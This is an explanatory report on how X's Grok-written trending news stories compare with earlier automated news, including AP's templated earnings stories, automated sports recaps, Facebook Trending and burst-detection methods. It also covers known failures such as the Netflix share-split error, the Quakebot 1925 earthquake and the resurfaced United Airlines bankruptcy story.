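# What earlier automated news products teach about AI-written trending stories

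## What is an AI-written trending story, and what came before it?

An AI-written trending story is a headline and short summary of a topic popular on a social platform, written by a language model, usually from users' posts. A language model is an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next, without filling in a fixed template. X, formerly Twitter, uses Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Each story on X contains a headline, a paragraph by Grok, a set of users' posts and a disclaimer.

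X's documentation for software developers includes a complete example, headlined "Nebius Group Stock Plunges 30% Despite Q3 Revenue Surge and Meta Deal". The three-sentence summary covers the company's quarterly revenue, its net loss of $119.6 million, a $3 billion contract with Meta, a share price of $83.58 on 14 November 2025, the average of analysts' price targets, and the view among X users that the fall is a chance to buy. There is also a "hook", a livelier one-line teaser in which the shares "cratered". Ten posts come with the story, along with a notice that it summarises posts on X and may change, and that "Grok can make mistakes, verify its outputs." Neither the $83.58 nor any other figure is linked to the post it came from, so verifying them would take some work.

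### The feature in 2026

X launched the feature in May 2024 as "Stories" and now calls the items News stories. X's *Search News*, a reference page for developers, defined one as "An AI generated news story" as of July 2026. Custom Timelines, which X released in April 2026, also run on Grok but are a different product. They give paying users feeds of posts on chosen topics, from design to real estate, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026).

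It is unclear who now sees the stories. The launch announcement, quoted in The Blaze's *X launches Stories feature, pushing news to users*, offered them to Premium subscribers, in the Explore tab, on the web and iPhones only. AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias, still described them as a feature of the paid plans later in 2024. But in April of that year Mashable had reported, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database, that Explore's trending stories were appearing in the sidebar of X's main homepage, where far more people would see them. X mentions neither Grok nor a Premium limit in its help pages on trends and Explore. In June 2026 Everything PR News, a public-relations trade site, was telling communications staff to assume that Grok will summarise any trend involving their brand, which is weak evidence that the stories reach many people. They may also be read outside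 X, because outside developers can search for them by keyword and retrieve any from the past 30 days. In Pew Research Center's *CEO of X steps down; platform's AI chatbot posts antisemitic messages*, from July 2025, 12% of Americans said they regularly get news on X, which gives an idea of how many might read the stories there.

Grok's source material seems to have stayed the same since the launch. The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* reported at the time that Grok worked only from users' posts about the news, not from the articles themselves, and Musk said it sometimes analysed "tens of thousands of X posts" for one summary. A year and a half later, the disclaimer on the Nebius story still describes a summary of posts. Journalism does get into these stories second-hand, mixed with everything else that people post. Users can paste long passages of news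 reports into their posts, as The Decoder pointed out, and the analysts' price target in the Nebius story almost certainly came from outside X.

According to Social Media Today, 80% of X users never post. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) says X has stayed relevant "by becoming more niche" in the four years since Musk bought it.

### Four steps from event to headline

An automated news product takes in material, selects a topic, checks it and writes about it, though some products skip a step, most often the check. In an invented example, a small earthquake shakes Port Ansel, a coastal town below a dam, at 7:42 one morning. The dam is undamaged. At 7:55 somebody posts a photograph of a burst dam in another country with the caption "Port Ansel dam, ten minutes ago", and four thousand people repost it.

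The first stage is intake, and a product can publish only what its source material contains. A seismological agency issues structured data, meaning facts in fixed fields, which here give the magnitude (4.1), the time and the distance from town but have no place for the dam. Users' posts are unstructured and include honest reports of rattling windows, jokes, questions from worried relatives and the photograph.

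A product needs an acceptance rule, which is the condition a topic must meet before readers see it. For the agency's data, the rule might be any earthquake above magnitude 4 within 50 kilometres of a town. For posts, the usual rule is a sudden rise in mentions. X's *Trends Recommendations* describes how the company finds its ordinary trends, and is the closest thing to a public account of how topics reach Grok. Software breaks posts into phrases, counts each phrase over several periods and scores how "trendy" it is. Machine-learning models then rank the results to maximise user engagement. "Port Ansel dam" would score very high because nobody used the phrase yesterday and thousands are using it this morning.

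This step may soon change. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the company's released source code, cites Musk's statement that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace X's recommendation algorithm. If the change applies to trends as well as the main feed, language models would help choose the topics and also write them up.

Checking means finding out whether the dam has burst. A checker looks for corroboration, which is support for a claim from sources that did not copy it from one another. Four thousand reposts of one photograph amount to one source, and a phone call to the dam's operator would be a second. X removes swear words and new accounts with few followers before it counts posts. The wrong photograph from a well-established account passes these filters, and X mentions no test of whether a claim is true.

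X says in its FAQ on trends, "We manually monitor Trends and work to add context". That sentence is probably out of date. The same FAQ presents work on the 2020 US election as current, and Mashable found in April 2024 that Musk had not brought back Twitter's old curation team or hired new editors to write the context, which Grok was writing instead.

Writing is the step that readers notice. The older automated method uses a template, in which software follows rules to fill blanks in prewritten text with structured data, such as "A magnitude __ earthquake struck __ kilometres from __ at __." The result is dull, but it is correct if the data are correct. A person who had made the phone call might write the headline "Magnitude 4.1 quake shakes Port Ansel; dam undamaged". A language model working from the posts could easily write a story headlined "Dam Bursts Above Port Ansel After Morning Earthquake",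 in clean prose, with a sentence on how frightened the residents are.

### Three kinds of product

Templated news stories and trending lists existed well before Grok. The Associated Press's automated reports on company earnings, for example, are templated. A trending module is the part of a site or app that lists topics or stories quickly gaining attention, and some companies have employed curators to approve, reject or describe its items. Facebook's Trending worked this way until August 2016. According to Facebook's own account, summarised by Poynter (2016), an algorithm surfaced topics with many mentions and a recent spike, a member of the Trending team reviewed them, and software then personalised the list for each user.

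| | Templated story | Trending module with curators | AI-written trending story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Associated Press earnings reports | Facebook Trending until August 2016 | News stories on X |
| Takes in | Structured data from a known supplier | Counts of what users mention, plus the news coverage that curators read | Users' posts |
| Who selects | Software, by a rule that people set in advance | Software proposes, a curator approves or rejects | Software |
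| Who checks | People check the data and the template beforehand | A curator, topic by topic | Nobody, in X's public descriptions |
| Who writes | Software fills in sentences that people wrote | A curator | A language model |
| Port Ansel | Reports the earthquake and leaves out the dam | Depends on the curator | Probably reports that the dam burst |

AI-written trending stories take their raw material, which is posts, and their selection method from the trending module. Like templated stories, they are produced without a person writing up each event. Templated stories didn't need that person because someone had already vouched for the data, whereas nobody has vouched for the posts.

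Trending modules have also run without curators. After August 2016, Facebook's module showed only topic names, with engineers overseeing the algorithm. Readers had to click to find out why a topic was popular. An AI-written story restores the explanation, so it includes assertions such as "the dam burst" where the list had only the name "Port Ansel".

### Faithful and false

Researchers who test AI summaries mostly measure faithfulness, which is agreement between a summary and the text it summarises, whether or not that text is true. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), a large recent example, tested 41,331 summaries that three web browsers (Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet) made of 13,777 news articles. A language model split each summary into sentences and labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, given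 the article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 15% or so were unverifiable.

The paper concludes that the summaries are more accurate than many people feared, which is fair for news articles. A reporter and an editor have usually worked on an article before software summarises it, so a summary that sticks to the article is about as accurate as their work. The same test would be far less reassuring for Port Ansel. With the four thousand reposts as the source text, a summary saying "the dam has burst" would count as faithful even though the dam is still standing.

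A summary can also be wrong because the model misreads harmless posts. Grok's false headlines since 2024 include both kinds of error. Columbia Journalism Review mentions one that apparently grew out of a joke about a basketball player, and AllSides mentions another that repeated a doctored screenshot. A model that reads more carefully should recognize the joke, but careful reading helps much less with the screenshot, because the posts really did contain the claim. To catch that error, the system would need information from outside the posts.

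### Timeline

- **July 2014:** The Associated Press began to automate its company-earnings stories.
- **Around 2015:** Twitter was telling users that its algorithm picked topics "popular now", a rule that X still gives in almost the same words.
- **May 2016:** Facebook explained publicly how its Trending module worked, after a Gizmodo report about its curators.
- **August 2016:** Facebook removed the written descriptions from Trending. It had recently laid off 26 contract editors and curators, Nieman Lab (2016) reported.
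- **June 2018:** Facebook closed Trending altogether.
- **2020:** Twitter started to add headlines and descriptions to some of its trends. Its own staff did the work, without AI, according to Geek News Central's *X Launches Stories Delivering News Summarized by Grok AI* (2024).
- **2022:** Musk bought Twitter.
- **April 2024:** Trending stories with text by Grok appeared in the sidebar of X's homepage.
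- **May 2024:** X launched "Stories" for Premium subscribers.
- **October 2025:** X deleted an AI-written news summary about the city of Kyoto and apologised, an incident that the OECD logged in OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Kyoto City Spread on X* (2025).
- **July 2026:** X's developer documentation listed the items as News stories.

### The question for the older record

Between the Twitter of 2020 and the X of 2024, the writer changed from a person to a language model, and the people who had looked at each trend before describing it also left. These are separate changes, though it is easy to credit or blame the model for both. Language models have improved enormously since 2024, so if templated stories and trending modules failed mostly at the writing, their history has little relevance now. If they failed because of what they took in, how they selected it or who checked it,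 the history still applies wherever those steps have stayed the same. For each past failure, we therefore need to know whether it came from the input, selection, writing or checking, and whether that step has changed.

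## Why did automated sports and earnings stories mostly work?

Software was writing stories about baseball games by 2009 and company earnings by 2014. As far as outsiders can tell, most of these stories were dull and correct. That was due in large part to decisions people made before the software wrote anything, which are easiest to see by following one story from start to finish.

### From a row of data to finished sentences

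In July 2026 the Associated Press (AP, 2026) published a short automated report on Netflix's second quarter. A note at the end credits Automated Insights, a software company in North Carolina, and Zacks Investment Research, which supplied the data. The table shows parts of the story next to the figures they were based on.

| Data | Derived fact | Words in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Profit: $3.4 billion | Above zero, so a profit and not a loss | "reported second-quarter profit of $3.4 billion" |
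| Profit per share: 80 cents. Average forecast of 12 analysts: 79 cents | 1 cent above the forecast | "topped Wall Street expectations" |
| Revenue: $12.56 billion. Average forecast of 11 analysts: $12.57 billion | $0.01 billion below the forecast | "did not meet Street forecasts" |
| Netflix's own revenue forecast for July to September: $12.86 billion | None needed | "expects revenue in the range of $12.86 billion" |

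According to Nieman Reports, which described the system in detail about a year after its launch, human analysts at Zacks read press releases, share prices and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They then build a data feed of the numbers AP has asked for.

Software then calculates the derived facts, mostly by subtraction, but somebody has to know which numbers to subtract. In 2015 the delivery company FedEx reported a quarterly loss of $3.16 a share. Analysts' forecasts leave out unusual costs, so AP's story compared their forecast of $2.70 a share with FedEx's adjusted earnings of $2.66 and reported a miss of 4 cents. Using the raw loss instead would have given a miss of $5.86.

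Next, the software applies rules to select the angle. Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor at AP, worked with colleagues to reduce earnings news to a handful of storylines, based on whether the company made a profit or a loss, whether it beat, met or missed forecasts, and whether it did better than a year earlier. A reporter has a feel for when a miss is big enough for the headline, but AP's editors had to set exact ranges for the software in advance. "You have to think of as many variables as you can," Patterson said, adding that even then you might not think of them all. The Netflix story is a mild example of a rigid rule's effect, because a reporter might well have described the revenue shortfall of less than a tenth of 1% as "in line with forecasts".

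The software, called Wordsmith, chooses the wording last. AP gave it a fixed vocabulary that follows the agency's style guide, with some random variation. A company usually "beats" or "misses" forecasts and occasionally "tops" or "falls short of" them. To avoid repeating a company's name, Wordsmith takes descriptions from a database, so Netflix is a "Los Gatos, California-based company" in one sentence and an "internet video service" in another. Other rules check for repetition across the story and add "also" when a second figure misses its forecast. Some phrasing is still awkward. "In the range of" suits Netflix's full-year forecast of $51 billion to $51.4 billion, but it reads oddly before the single figure of $12.86 billion. Presumably the editors wrote that sentence for two numbers and Netflix gave only one.

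The finished story goes onto AP's wire, the feed that newspapers and websites subscribe to, as little as a minute after the earnings data come out. If Zacks adds a number later, Wordsmith re-evaluates the whole row and generates a new story.

### The Associated Press programme

Before July 2014, AP's reporters wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter, aiming for 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of a company's press release. In its launch announcement, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* (Colford), AP expected automation to raise the number to as many as 4,400. It had passed 3,000 by early 2015, and by 2017 it was over 3,700, according to an AP report that Nieman Lab covered. Most of the added companies were small, had been dropped or never covered by AP, and mattered mainly to local papers. AP also estimated that automation had freed a fifth of the time its staff used to spend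 on earnings.

Selecting the stories took almost no judgement. AP extended the system to public companies with a market value above $75 million, all of which must report their results. Under this rule, nobody can get a company covered by making it look popular.

Patterson told White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, that early testing turned up "a fair number of errors", which AP, Zacks and Automated Insights then fixed together. During the first quarter of live use, editors read every story before it went out. After that, AP kept reporters on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220. AP was publishing about 3,500 stories a quarter, so for more than nine in ten companies, the story went out without a human reading it first.

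ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had a similar experience when it used software from a rival company, Narrative Science, to describe 52,000 American schools. Most of the first drafts contained errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the text. ProPublica's editors marked up the drafts, the developers changed the code, and the editors eventually trusted the output.

The biggest advantage of templates is probably that an editor can find an error in a sample of stories and correct it in all of them. A faulty rule makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur. If a template prints revenue where profit belongs, an editor who reads a few dozen drafts will almost certainly notice, and one change to the code fixes the thousands of stories that nobody will read in advance. This works as long as the other stories resemble the sample.

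It is harder to say whether the automated stories were more accurate than the ones reporters used to write. Automated Insights, the vendor, said in its press release *Automation Helps AP Publish 10 Times More Earnings Stories* (2015) that they contained "far fewer errors than their manual counterparts". Patterson said much the same on AP's behalf, and AP's strategy manager repeated the point in Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles* (2017). None of them gave a figure, and Patterson declined to provide exact error rates when Nieman Reports asked. The claim comes from the vendor and from AP, a customer that had invested in the vendor.

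The claim is still plausible. Tom Kent, AP's standards editor, pointed out that reporters on deadline used to mix up revenue and income, and software doesn't get tired. The one number AP released was two published errors traced to the algorithm in about the first year, probably out of more than 10,000 stories. That count leaves out mistakes in the data, which AP said were the only kind it still saw.

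### Games

Automated sports stories came before earnings stories and needed cleverer rules. Earnings data has an obvious lead, but a baseball game consists of several hundred small events, most of them unimportant. In 2009, students at Northwestern University built a program called StatsMonkey to find the important ones. *Machine-Generated News a Threat to Journalists?* (Gordon, 2009), an account by one of the professors on the project, explains how it worked.

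StatsMonkey imported the box score (the table of each player's statistics) and a record of every play, then measured how far each play changed a team's chance of winning. A home run that raised a team's chance from 30% to 75% would score 0.45, while one by a team already leading 9–0 would score almost nothing. From the plays with the highest scores, the program picked a storyline, such as a comeback or a duel between pitchers, and built a headline and story around it. It could also add history, such as the fact that a hit had ended a player's five-game drought. *Automating the News* (Diakopoulos, 2019) lists other angles that such systems use, including "heroic individual performance" and "came out of a slump".

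Narrative Science grew out of the same project. Its chief technology officer, Kristian Hammond, told Paskin (2010), in *The Future of Journalism?*, that the company had to set different thresholds for different readers. A margin that counts as a blowout in professional football might embarrass a high-school team, and no parent wants to read that a child "disappointed everybody". Some content was required, such as the pitching in a baseball story. Like AP, the company at first had people read every story of a new type, but by the end of the baseball season the stories went out automatically.

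The best-known success of these systems is a story about a perfect game, a baseball game in which a pitcher lets no opposing batter reach base. Will Roberts of the University of Virginia threw one against George Washington University in 2011, and the losing university's website didn't mention it until the second-to-last paragraph of its story. The sports site Deadspin wrongly assumed that a machine had written the piece. KPBS's *Big Swing* (2011) recounts that Narrative Science then ran the game's data through its software, which put the perfect game in the first sentence, and that Deadspin conceded the machine's version was better. The comparison was uneven, since the company already knew what everybody was looking for and the human author worked for the losing team. Still, it shows that software applies a rule such as "lead with the rarest event" every time.

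Narrative Science's software wrote more than 1.2 million recaps in 2012 for GameChanger, an app that amateur teams use to keep score, according to ABCA's *The Sultan of Stats*. In 2016 AP began to automate reports on minor league baseball, covering 142 teams and more than 10,000 games a year (Mullin, 2016). The data came from MLB Advanced Media, the leagues' official statistician. The average story was 150 to 225 words, according to *Minor League Baseball Recaps*, AP's notice to sports editors.

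The Washington Post's system, Heliograf, produced far fewer articles, about 850 in its first year. Some 500 covered the 2016 elections, and most of the others were short reports and alerts on the Rio Olympics. Columbia Journalism Review (2016) described its output as templated stories built from scores and tallies. The Post also had Heliograf alert its journalists when election results started to move in an unexpected direction, a more modest task that was perhaps more useful than writing the story.

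Gordon acknowledged that StatsMonkey would miss events that a box score doesn't record. In a 2003 playoff game, for example, a Chicago Cubs fan reached for a foul ball that a fielder might otherwise have caught, and people still talk about it.

### Netflix and the missing sevens

On 15 July 2015, AP published an automated story headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". Netflix had beaten the forecasts, and its shares jumped about 10% that evening. The error came from a share split. Netflix had just replaced each share with seven, so each new share earned a seventh as much.

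Wordsmith compared Netflix's profit of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents, but the profit was per new, smaller share. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explained the same day that the forecast was per old share. Each old share equalled seven new ones, so Netflix had beaten the forecast. It had earned 6 × 7 = 42 cents per old share against a forecast of 32, or 6 cents per new share against 32 ÷ 7, about 4.6.

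The same mistake spoiled a second sentence. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the story as reporting that Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". Each share was at 29% of its January price, but an investor who owned one share in January now owned seven, so the investment had roughly doubled in value (7 × 0.29 = 2.03).

AP blamed the data. "If the data's bad you get a bad story," Patterson said, and Nieman Reports agreed that the forecasts should have reflected the split. The error did begin there, but Netflix (2015) had announced the split on 23 June, along with the date on which trading at the new price would start. The story was still released because AP had removed the human reader without giving Wordsmith a rule for holding back stories with implausible numbers, such as a 71% fall at a company whose shares were soaring. The Los Angeles Times and CNBC both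 carried the false version, and uncorrected copies stayed online after AP issued a correction.

One of AP's own reporters also made a mistake about the split that day. Liedtke's *Correction* fixed his story, which had placed the split in the previous week. The story still correctly reported earnings two cents above the forecast, and it described the rise in the shares. Anyone who knew that the split had caused the price drop could get its date wrong and still understand that Netflix was having a good year.

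Some stories misled readers even though every number in them was right. In 2016 Telaria, a small video-advertising company then called Tremor Video, restated part of its revenue, which made the new figures hard to compare with the old. An AP story reported a 30% fall without explaining this. *How automated earnings stories may miss the news* (Roush, 2018) reports that the company's head of investor relations said the shares dropped 15% and he had to explain the matter to the board. He had a reason to blame the story, and the results themselves could have caused the drop. But he conceded that AP had printed nothing incorrect. AP had deliberately left such context out of its templates, partly because it couldn't get the details into structured form fast enough and partly to keep the stories accurate.

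### The earthquake of 1925

Quakebot, a program at the Los Angeles Times, was a real version of the earthquake template in the Port Ansel example. It used earthquake alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) to draft a short report on any quake above magnitude 3.0. Reporters were supposed to review each draft before publishing it, and the review and publication still took under five minutes.

On 21 June 2017 the Times reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. A seismologist had told the USGS that its records gave the wrong location for the earthquake, and researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the entry, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). The agency's software misread the correction as a new event and sent an alert. Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver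 over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* reported that the Times retracted its story 20 minutes later. The Times also deleted an automated tweet. TheWrap's *Fake California Earthquake Alert Sends Twitter Into a Tizzy* (2017) reproduces the newspaper's posts explaining that "The USGS alert was incorrect."

Again the error began in the data, this time from a highly trustworthy supplier. But the alert dated the earthquake 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. That date kept most other news organisations from acting on the alert, according to *California earthquake alarm sounded*, a BBC report. A rule rejecting earthquakes dated in the future would have stopped the story, as would checking the USGS website, where the quake never appeared.

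The usual human review evidently didn't stop it either. The Times called its tweet automated, so most likely nobody saw it before it went out. The Times had also treated a preliminary feed as a finished one, even though the USGS had warned its users. CBS News noted that the alerts carry a notice that no seismologist has reviewed them, and that false alarms are fairly common, but rarely for such a large quake near so many people.

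### A team with no mascot

In August 2023 the Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper owned by the Gannett chain, published a report on a high-school soccer match produced by software from a company called LedeAI. The first sentence reported Worthington Christian's 2–1 win over Westerville North, but it had the unfilled placeholders "winning team mascot" and "losing team mascot" where the teams' nicknames belonged.

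The missing nicknames were a trivial gap in the data. The serious fault was in the template, which needed a rule for empty fields, such as leaving the nickname out of the sentence. The release step also failed, since anyone who read the first line would have caught the error. The Dispatch's principles required staff to verify AI-generated content, but Gannett did not answer when asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the recaps, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023).

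Readers also mocked the wording. The same soccer report described the scoreboard as "in hibernation", and other LedeAI recaps offered "close encounters of the athletic kind". AP had limited variation to plain verbs, but LedeAI varied its wording too much. TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback* noted that the recaps generally left out players' names, a big omission in local sport. Gannett paused the experiment and added correction notices to the articles for "errors in coding, programming or style", according to Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories*.

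In WNYC's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, LedeAI defended its stories as accurate as long as the data are. The most widely shared examples support this. They were embarrassing and badly written, but none had a wrong score. This is surprising because the scores came from ScoreStream, where members of the public submit results.

### Language models on the same beat

Sports organisations have since tried language models on similar material. In September 2024 ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, began using Microsoft's AI to write recaps of women's soccer and lacrosse matches that its site had not covered before. The model worked from event data or transcripts, and ESPN promised that a human editor would review each one.

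When the trial began, the sample recap in ESPN's promotional post got the Washington Spirit's record wrong, as Defector's *ESPN Masks Cynical AI Pivot As Benevolent Coverage Of Underserved Sports* pointed out. ESPN deleted the post. It is unclear whether the model or its data caused the mistake. A template would copy a team's wins and losses directly from a data field, so if the model was to blame, it introduced a kind of error that templates had mostly eliminated.

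That same weekend Alex Morgan, one of the most famous players in American soccer, played the last match of her career. She took a penalty, left her boots on the field and waved to a crowd chanting her name. ESPN's 215-word recap didn't mention her. Awful Announcing (2024) acknowledged that the recap was arguably accurate, and ESPN added Morgan the next morning. An editor was meant to have reviewed the recap, but omissions are harder to spot than errors, particularly for an editor checking sentences against match data. Better writing software would not have helped much unless someone had supplied the fact that this was her last match.

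Major League Soccer went further in 2025 and published recaps with a notice that editorial staff had not reviewed them. Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* (2025) reports angry reactions from journalists and fans, mostly about the league's refusal to pay people for the work, and identifies no factual error in the articles. Two or three recaps are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest that language models can handle match data tolerably well.

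Earnings stories have changed less. Twelve years after the launch, AP's Netflix story still came from Automated Insights and Zacks, and its wording was much like that of 2015. AP may have commercial reasons for keeping the arrangement, but a language model would also add little to eight sentences about one row of numbers. A template copies a figure such as "80 cents" directly from a data field, so it cannot change the number.

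### How much depended on narrow subjects and trusted data?

The writing was safe to automate because the subject was narrow. Patterson's team could list nearly everything that happens in an earnings report, and editors could read enough drafts to find most of the faulty rules. After that, according to AP, almost all the remaining errors came from the data. A narrow subject doesn't prevent those errors. Quakebot's subject was even narrower, but it still reported a 92-year-old earthquake as new.

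Trusted data therefore mattered more, at least once the rules were working. Zacks, the USGS and MLB Advanced Media employed people to get the numbers right, and the news organisations relied on that work so heavily that they stopped checking it. This was usually reasonable, but it went wrong when something unusual happened, such as a share split or a correction to an old record, because the template's assumptions about the data no longer held.

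The scores for amateur sports recaps came from coaches, parents and fans, who entered them into GameChanger and ScoreStream. Nobody vouched for these people in the way that AP could vouch for Zacks. It probably helped that they could make only a few kinds of error. A fan can enter 3–1 instead of 2–1, but can't use a score field to report a rumour that the coach has been arrested. Fixed fields seem to give some protection even when strangers fill them in, although how often those scores were wrong is unknown.

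X's example story about Nebius is similar in content to AP's story about Netflix. AP's figures came from a supplier it could telephone, in data fields with fixed meanings. Grok took its figures from posts, where a forecast made before a share split looks the same as one made after it. Grok's next story may also be about a flood or a celebrity's death, so editors can't write the storylines in advance. Because AI-written trending stories lack both conditions that made templates reliable, the good record of templates is only weak evidence that these stories will work. The failures of automated news are more directly relevant, since AP and the Los Angeles Times each published a falsehood that one simple check would have caught, despite having narrow subjects and professional suppliers.

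## How does software decide that something is trending, and how is it fooled?

A trending module usually accepts a phrase when mentions of it rise suddenly, which software identifies through burst detection. The software compares each phrase's count in a window of time, such as an hour, with what is normal for that phrase, then ranks phrases by the size of the rise, so a large count alone isn't enough. In December 2010, some users suspected Twitter of blocking #wikileaks because it was missing from the trends list. Twitter replied that it had blocked nothing and that talk about WikiLeaks wasn't growing fast enough compared with an average day.

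### Scoring a burst

One of the simplest scores appears in *trending topics in tweets about cheese part1* (2010), a blog post that looked for spikes in 430,000 tweets mentioning cheese:

score = (current count − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The mean is the usual count, and the standard deviation measures how far counts typically stray from it. The post also suggests treating a topic as trending if its score is above 3, which means its count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

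| Topic | Compared with | Mean | Standard deviation | Count this hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #lunch at noon | Previous noons | 10,000 | 800 | 10,600 | 0.75 |
| #lunch at noon | All hours of the day | 1,375 | 1,800 | 10,600 | 5.1 |
| "Port Ansel" after the earthquake | All hours of the day | 3 | 2 | 4,000 | About 2,000 |

Lunch gets more than twice as many mentions as Port Ansel but only a tiny fraction of its score. The score in the second row depends heavily on what the count is compared with. If people mention lunch 10,000 times at noon and 1,000 times in every other hour, software that ignores the time of day will label lunch as trending every noon. In 2015 Twitter's data scientists recommended adjusting the expected count for the hour and the day of the week.

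The formula also fails on rare phrases. "Port Ansel dam" was new that morning, so its mean and standard deviation are both zero and the formula doesn't work. A product therefore needs a minimum count, but no value is correct, because a lower minimum catches real events sooner and also lets in more false alarms.

Twitter's own system estimated the usual level differently. Fedoryszak, Frederick and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Event Detection on Social Data Streams*, give the formula, which the system applied to each location separately:

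expected mentions = (all posts in a short window ÷ all posts in a long window) × the topic's mentions in the long window

Suppose a country's users sent 24 million posts yesterday and 1 million in the past hour. A name that came up 72 times yesterday should have come up 72 ÷ 24 = 3 times in that hour, and the software compares this estimate with the actual count. The estimate rises and falls with total traffic, so a busy evening doesn't make everything trend. But because the software compares one hour with a whole day, it would still flag #lunch at noon, when a larger share of posts are about lunch. Facebook's staff removed such topics by hand. The #lunch example comes from *Search FYI*, the company's August 2016 announcement about Trending.

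Before counting, Twitter's system removed similar tweets and limited how much one user could add to a trend. Four thousand reposts of the dam photograph with no added text might count for little, but people who share a shocking picture often add their own words. After scoring, the system grouped trending terms that appeared in the same posts. In the engineers' example, three tweets mention "iphone" and two of them also mention "#appleevent", which gives a similarity of 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82 out of 1. "Earthquake" and "dam" would probably be grouped too, so whoever described the group would receive a real event and a false one as a single topic.

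Scores like these are calculated separately for each window, so a noisy topic can flicker on and off the list. In *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, Kleinberg (2002) described a fuller method, which he first wanted for organising his own e-mail. In its simplest version, messages on a topic come from a source that is in either a slow state or a fast one. Software looks for the sequence of states that best fits the gaps between messages, with a penalty for every switch.

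In an invented example, the slow state averages one message an hour and the fast state ten, with a 1% chance of a switch before each message. On Kleinberg's logarithmic scale, a six-minute gap fits the fast state better by 1.4 points, while each switch carries a penalty of ln(99), or 4.6. Switching up and back down carries a penalty of 9.2, so it takes seven six-minute gaps in a row to count as a burst, and a flurry of three or four messages is too short. Kleinberg's full model adds faster and faster states, so it can find short, intense bursts inside long, mild ones.

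### Attention without truth

All these methods work from counts and times. Fedoryszak and colleagues at Twitter borrowed from earlier researchers the idea that an event is something important tied to a particular time and place, and they took an unusual amount of talk about a topic as the sign of importance. This definition is sensible for software that sees only posts, but it makes a false rumour about a burst dam as much an event as a real burst dam. A hoax, a joke, a rumour and a disaster can all produce the same curve, with almost no mentions at first, then a steep climb and a slow decline.

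The rest of X's process does little to check whether a trend is true. X gives each trend a "health score" and filters out the unhealthy ones, but doesn't explain what health means. The rules in X's FAQ cover profanity, violations of its general rules and the privacy of crime victims and minors, so the score probably concerns abuse. If a user reports a trend as "harmful or spammy", X hides it from that user. X also selects trends by location and interests. In an early round of ranking, a trend's similarity to a user's interests counts for 50% more than its trend score. The rumour about the dam would therefore tend to reach people in and around Port Ansel, who have the most reason to act on it.

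### The bankruptcy that happened twice

In September 2008, a nearly six-year-old news story briefly wiped out three-quarters of the share price of United Airlines' parent company, although nobody had meant to deceive anyone. The story, a Chicago Tribune report on the company's December 2002 filing for bankruptcy protection, was still in an online archive that the Tribune shared with the Sun-Sentinel, a sister paper in Florida.

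The overnight times in the table come from the records of Google, in Cohen's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008), and of the newspapers' owner, Tribune Company, in *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008). Monday's times and prices come from *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

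| Eastern time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 7 September, 1:00 a.m. | One visitor opens the old article on the Sun-Sentinel's site | $12.30 (Friday's close) |
| 1:36 a.m. | Google's crawler finds a new link to it under "Popular Stories: Business" and indexes it as a new story | |
| 1:40 a.m. | The first reader arrives from Google News | |
| Monday 8 September, about 10:53 a.m. | An employee of an investment newsletter posts a summary on Bloomberg's service for financial professionals | $11.85 |
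| 10:57 a.m. | The price begins to fall steeply | |
| 11:00 a.m. | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:07 a.m. | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 a.m. | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

Tribune Company believed that the single visit at 1:00 a.m. had put the story on the list of most-viewed articles, because hardly anyone was reading the business section at that hour. But Google's copy of the page from 1:17 a.m. had no link to the story. Perhaps the list was slow to update, or a later visit put the story there. Either way, a handful of clicks was apparently enough in the middle of the night, because a small number stands out when the usual count is low, as it does with rare phrases.

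The article carried no date, but the page showed the current date above it, so Google's software dated the story 7 September. Tribune Company complained that Google's crawler had already visited the same article at the same address on 2 and 3 September and had apparently treated it as old. Cohen said Google News first crawled it after following the new link.

People then failed to catch the error. Freed (2008), in *Site posts old story on bankrupt United*, reports that the newsletter's employee had searched Google for "bankruptcy" and "2008" and found the article at the top of the results. Freed puts the posting at 10:43, ten minutes earlier than the New York Fed's economists do. Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008) gives the Bloomberg headline as "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs". Richard Lehmann, the newsletter's president,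 defended the summary as "a very accurate translation" of the Tribune's story and added, "The only thing was, it was five years ago."

The text contained a strong clue that the story was old, because it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12. But traders had only the summary and a few minutes. Everyone in the chain also had some reason to trust the previous link, although all the signals went back to one article. The newspaper's list suggested that readers were interested, Google's date suggested that the story was new, and Bloomberg's screen suggested that somebody had checked it.

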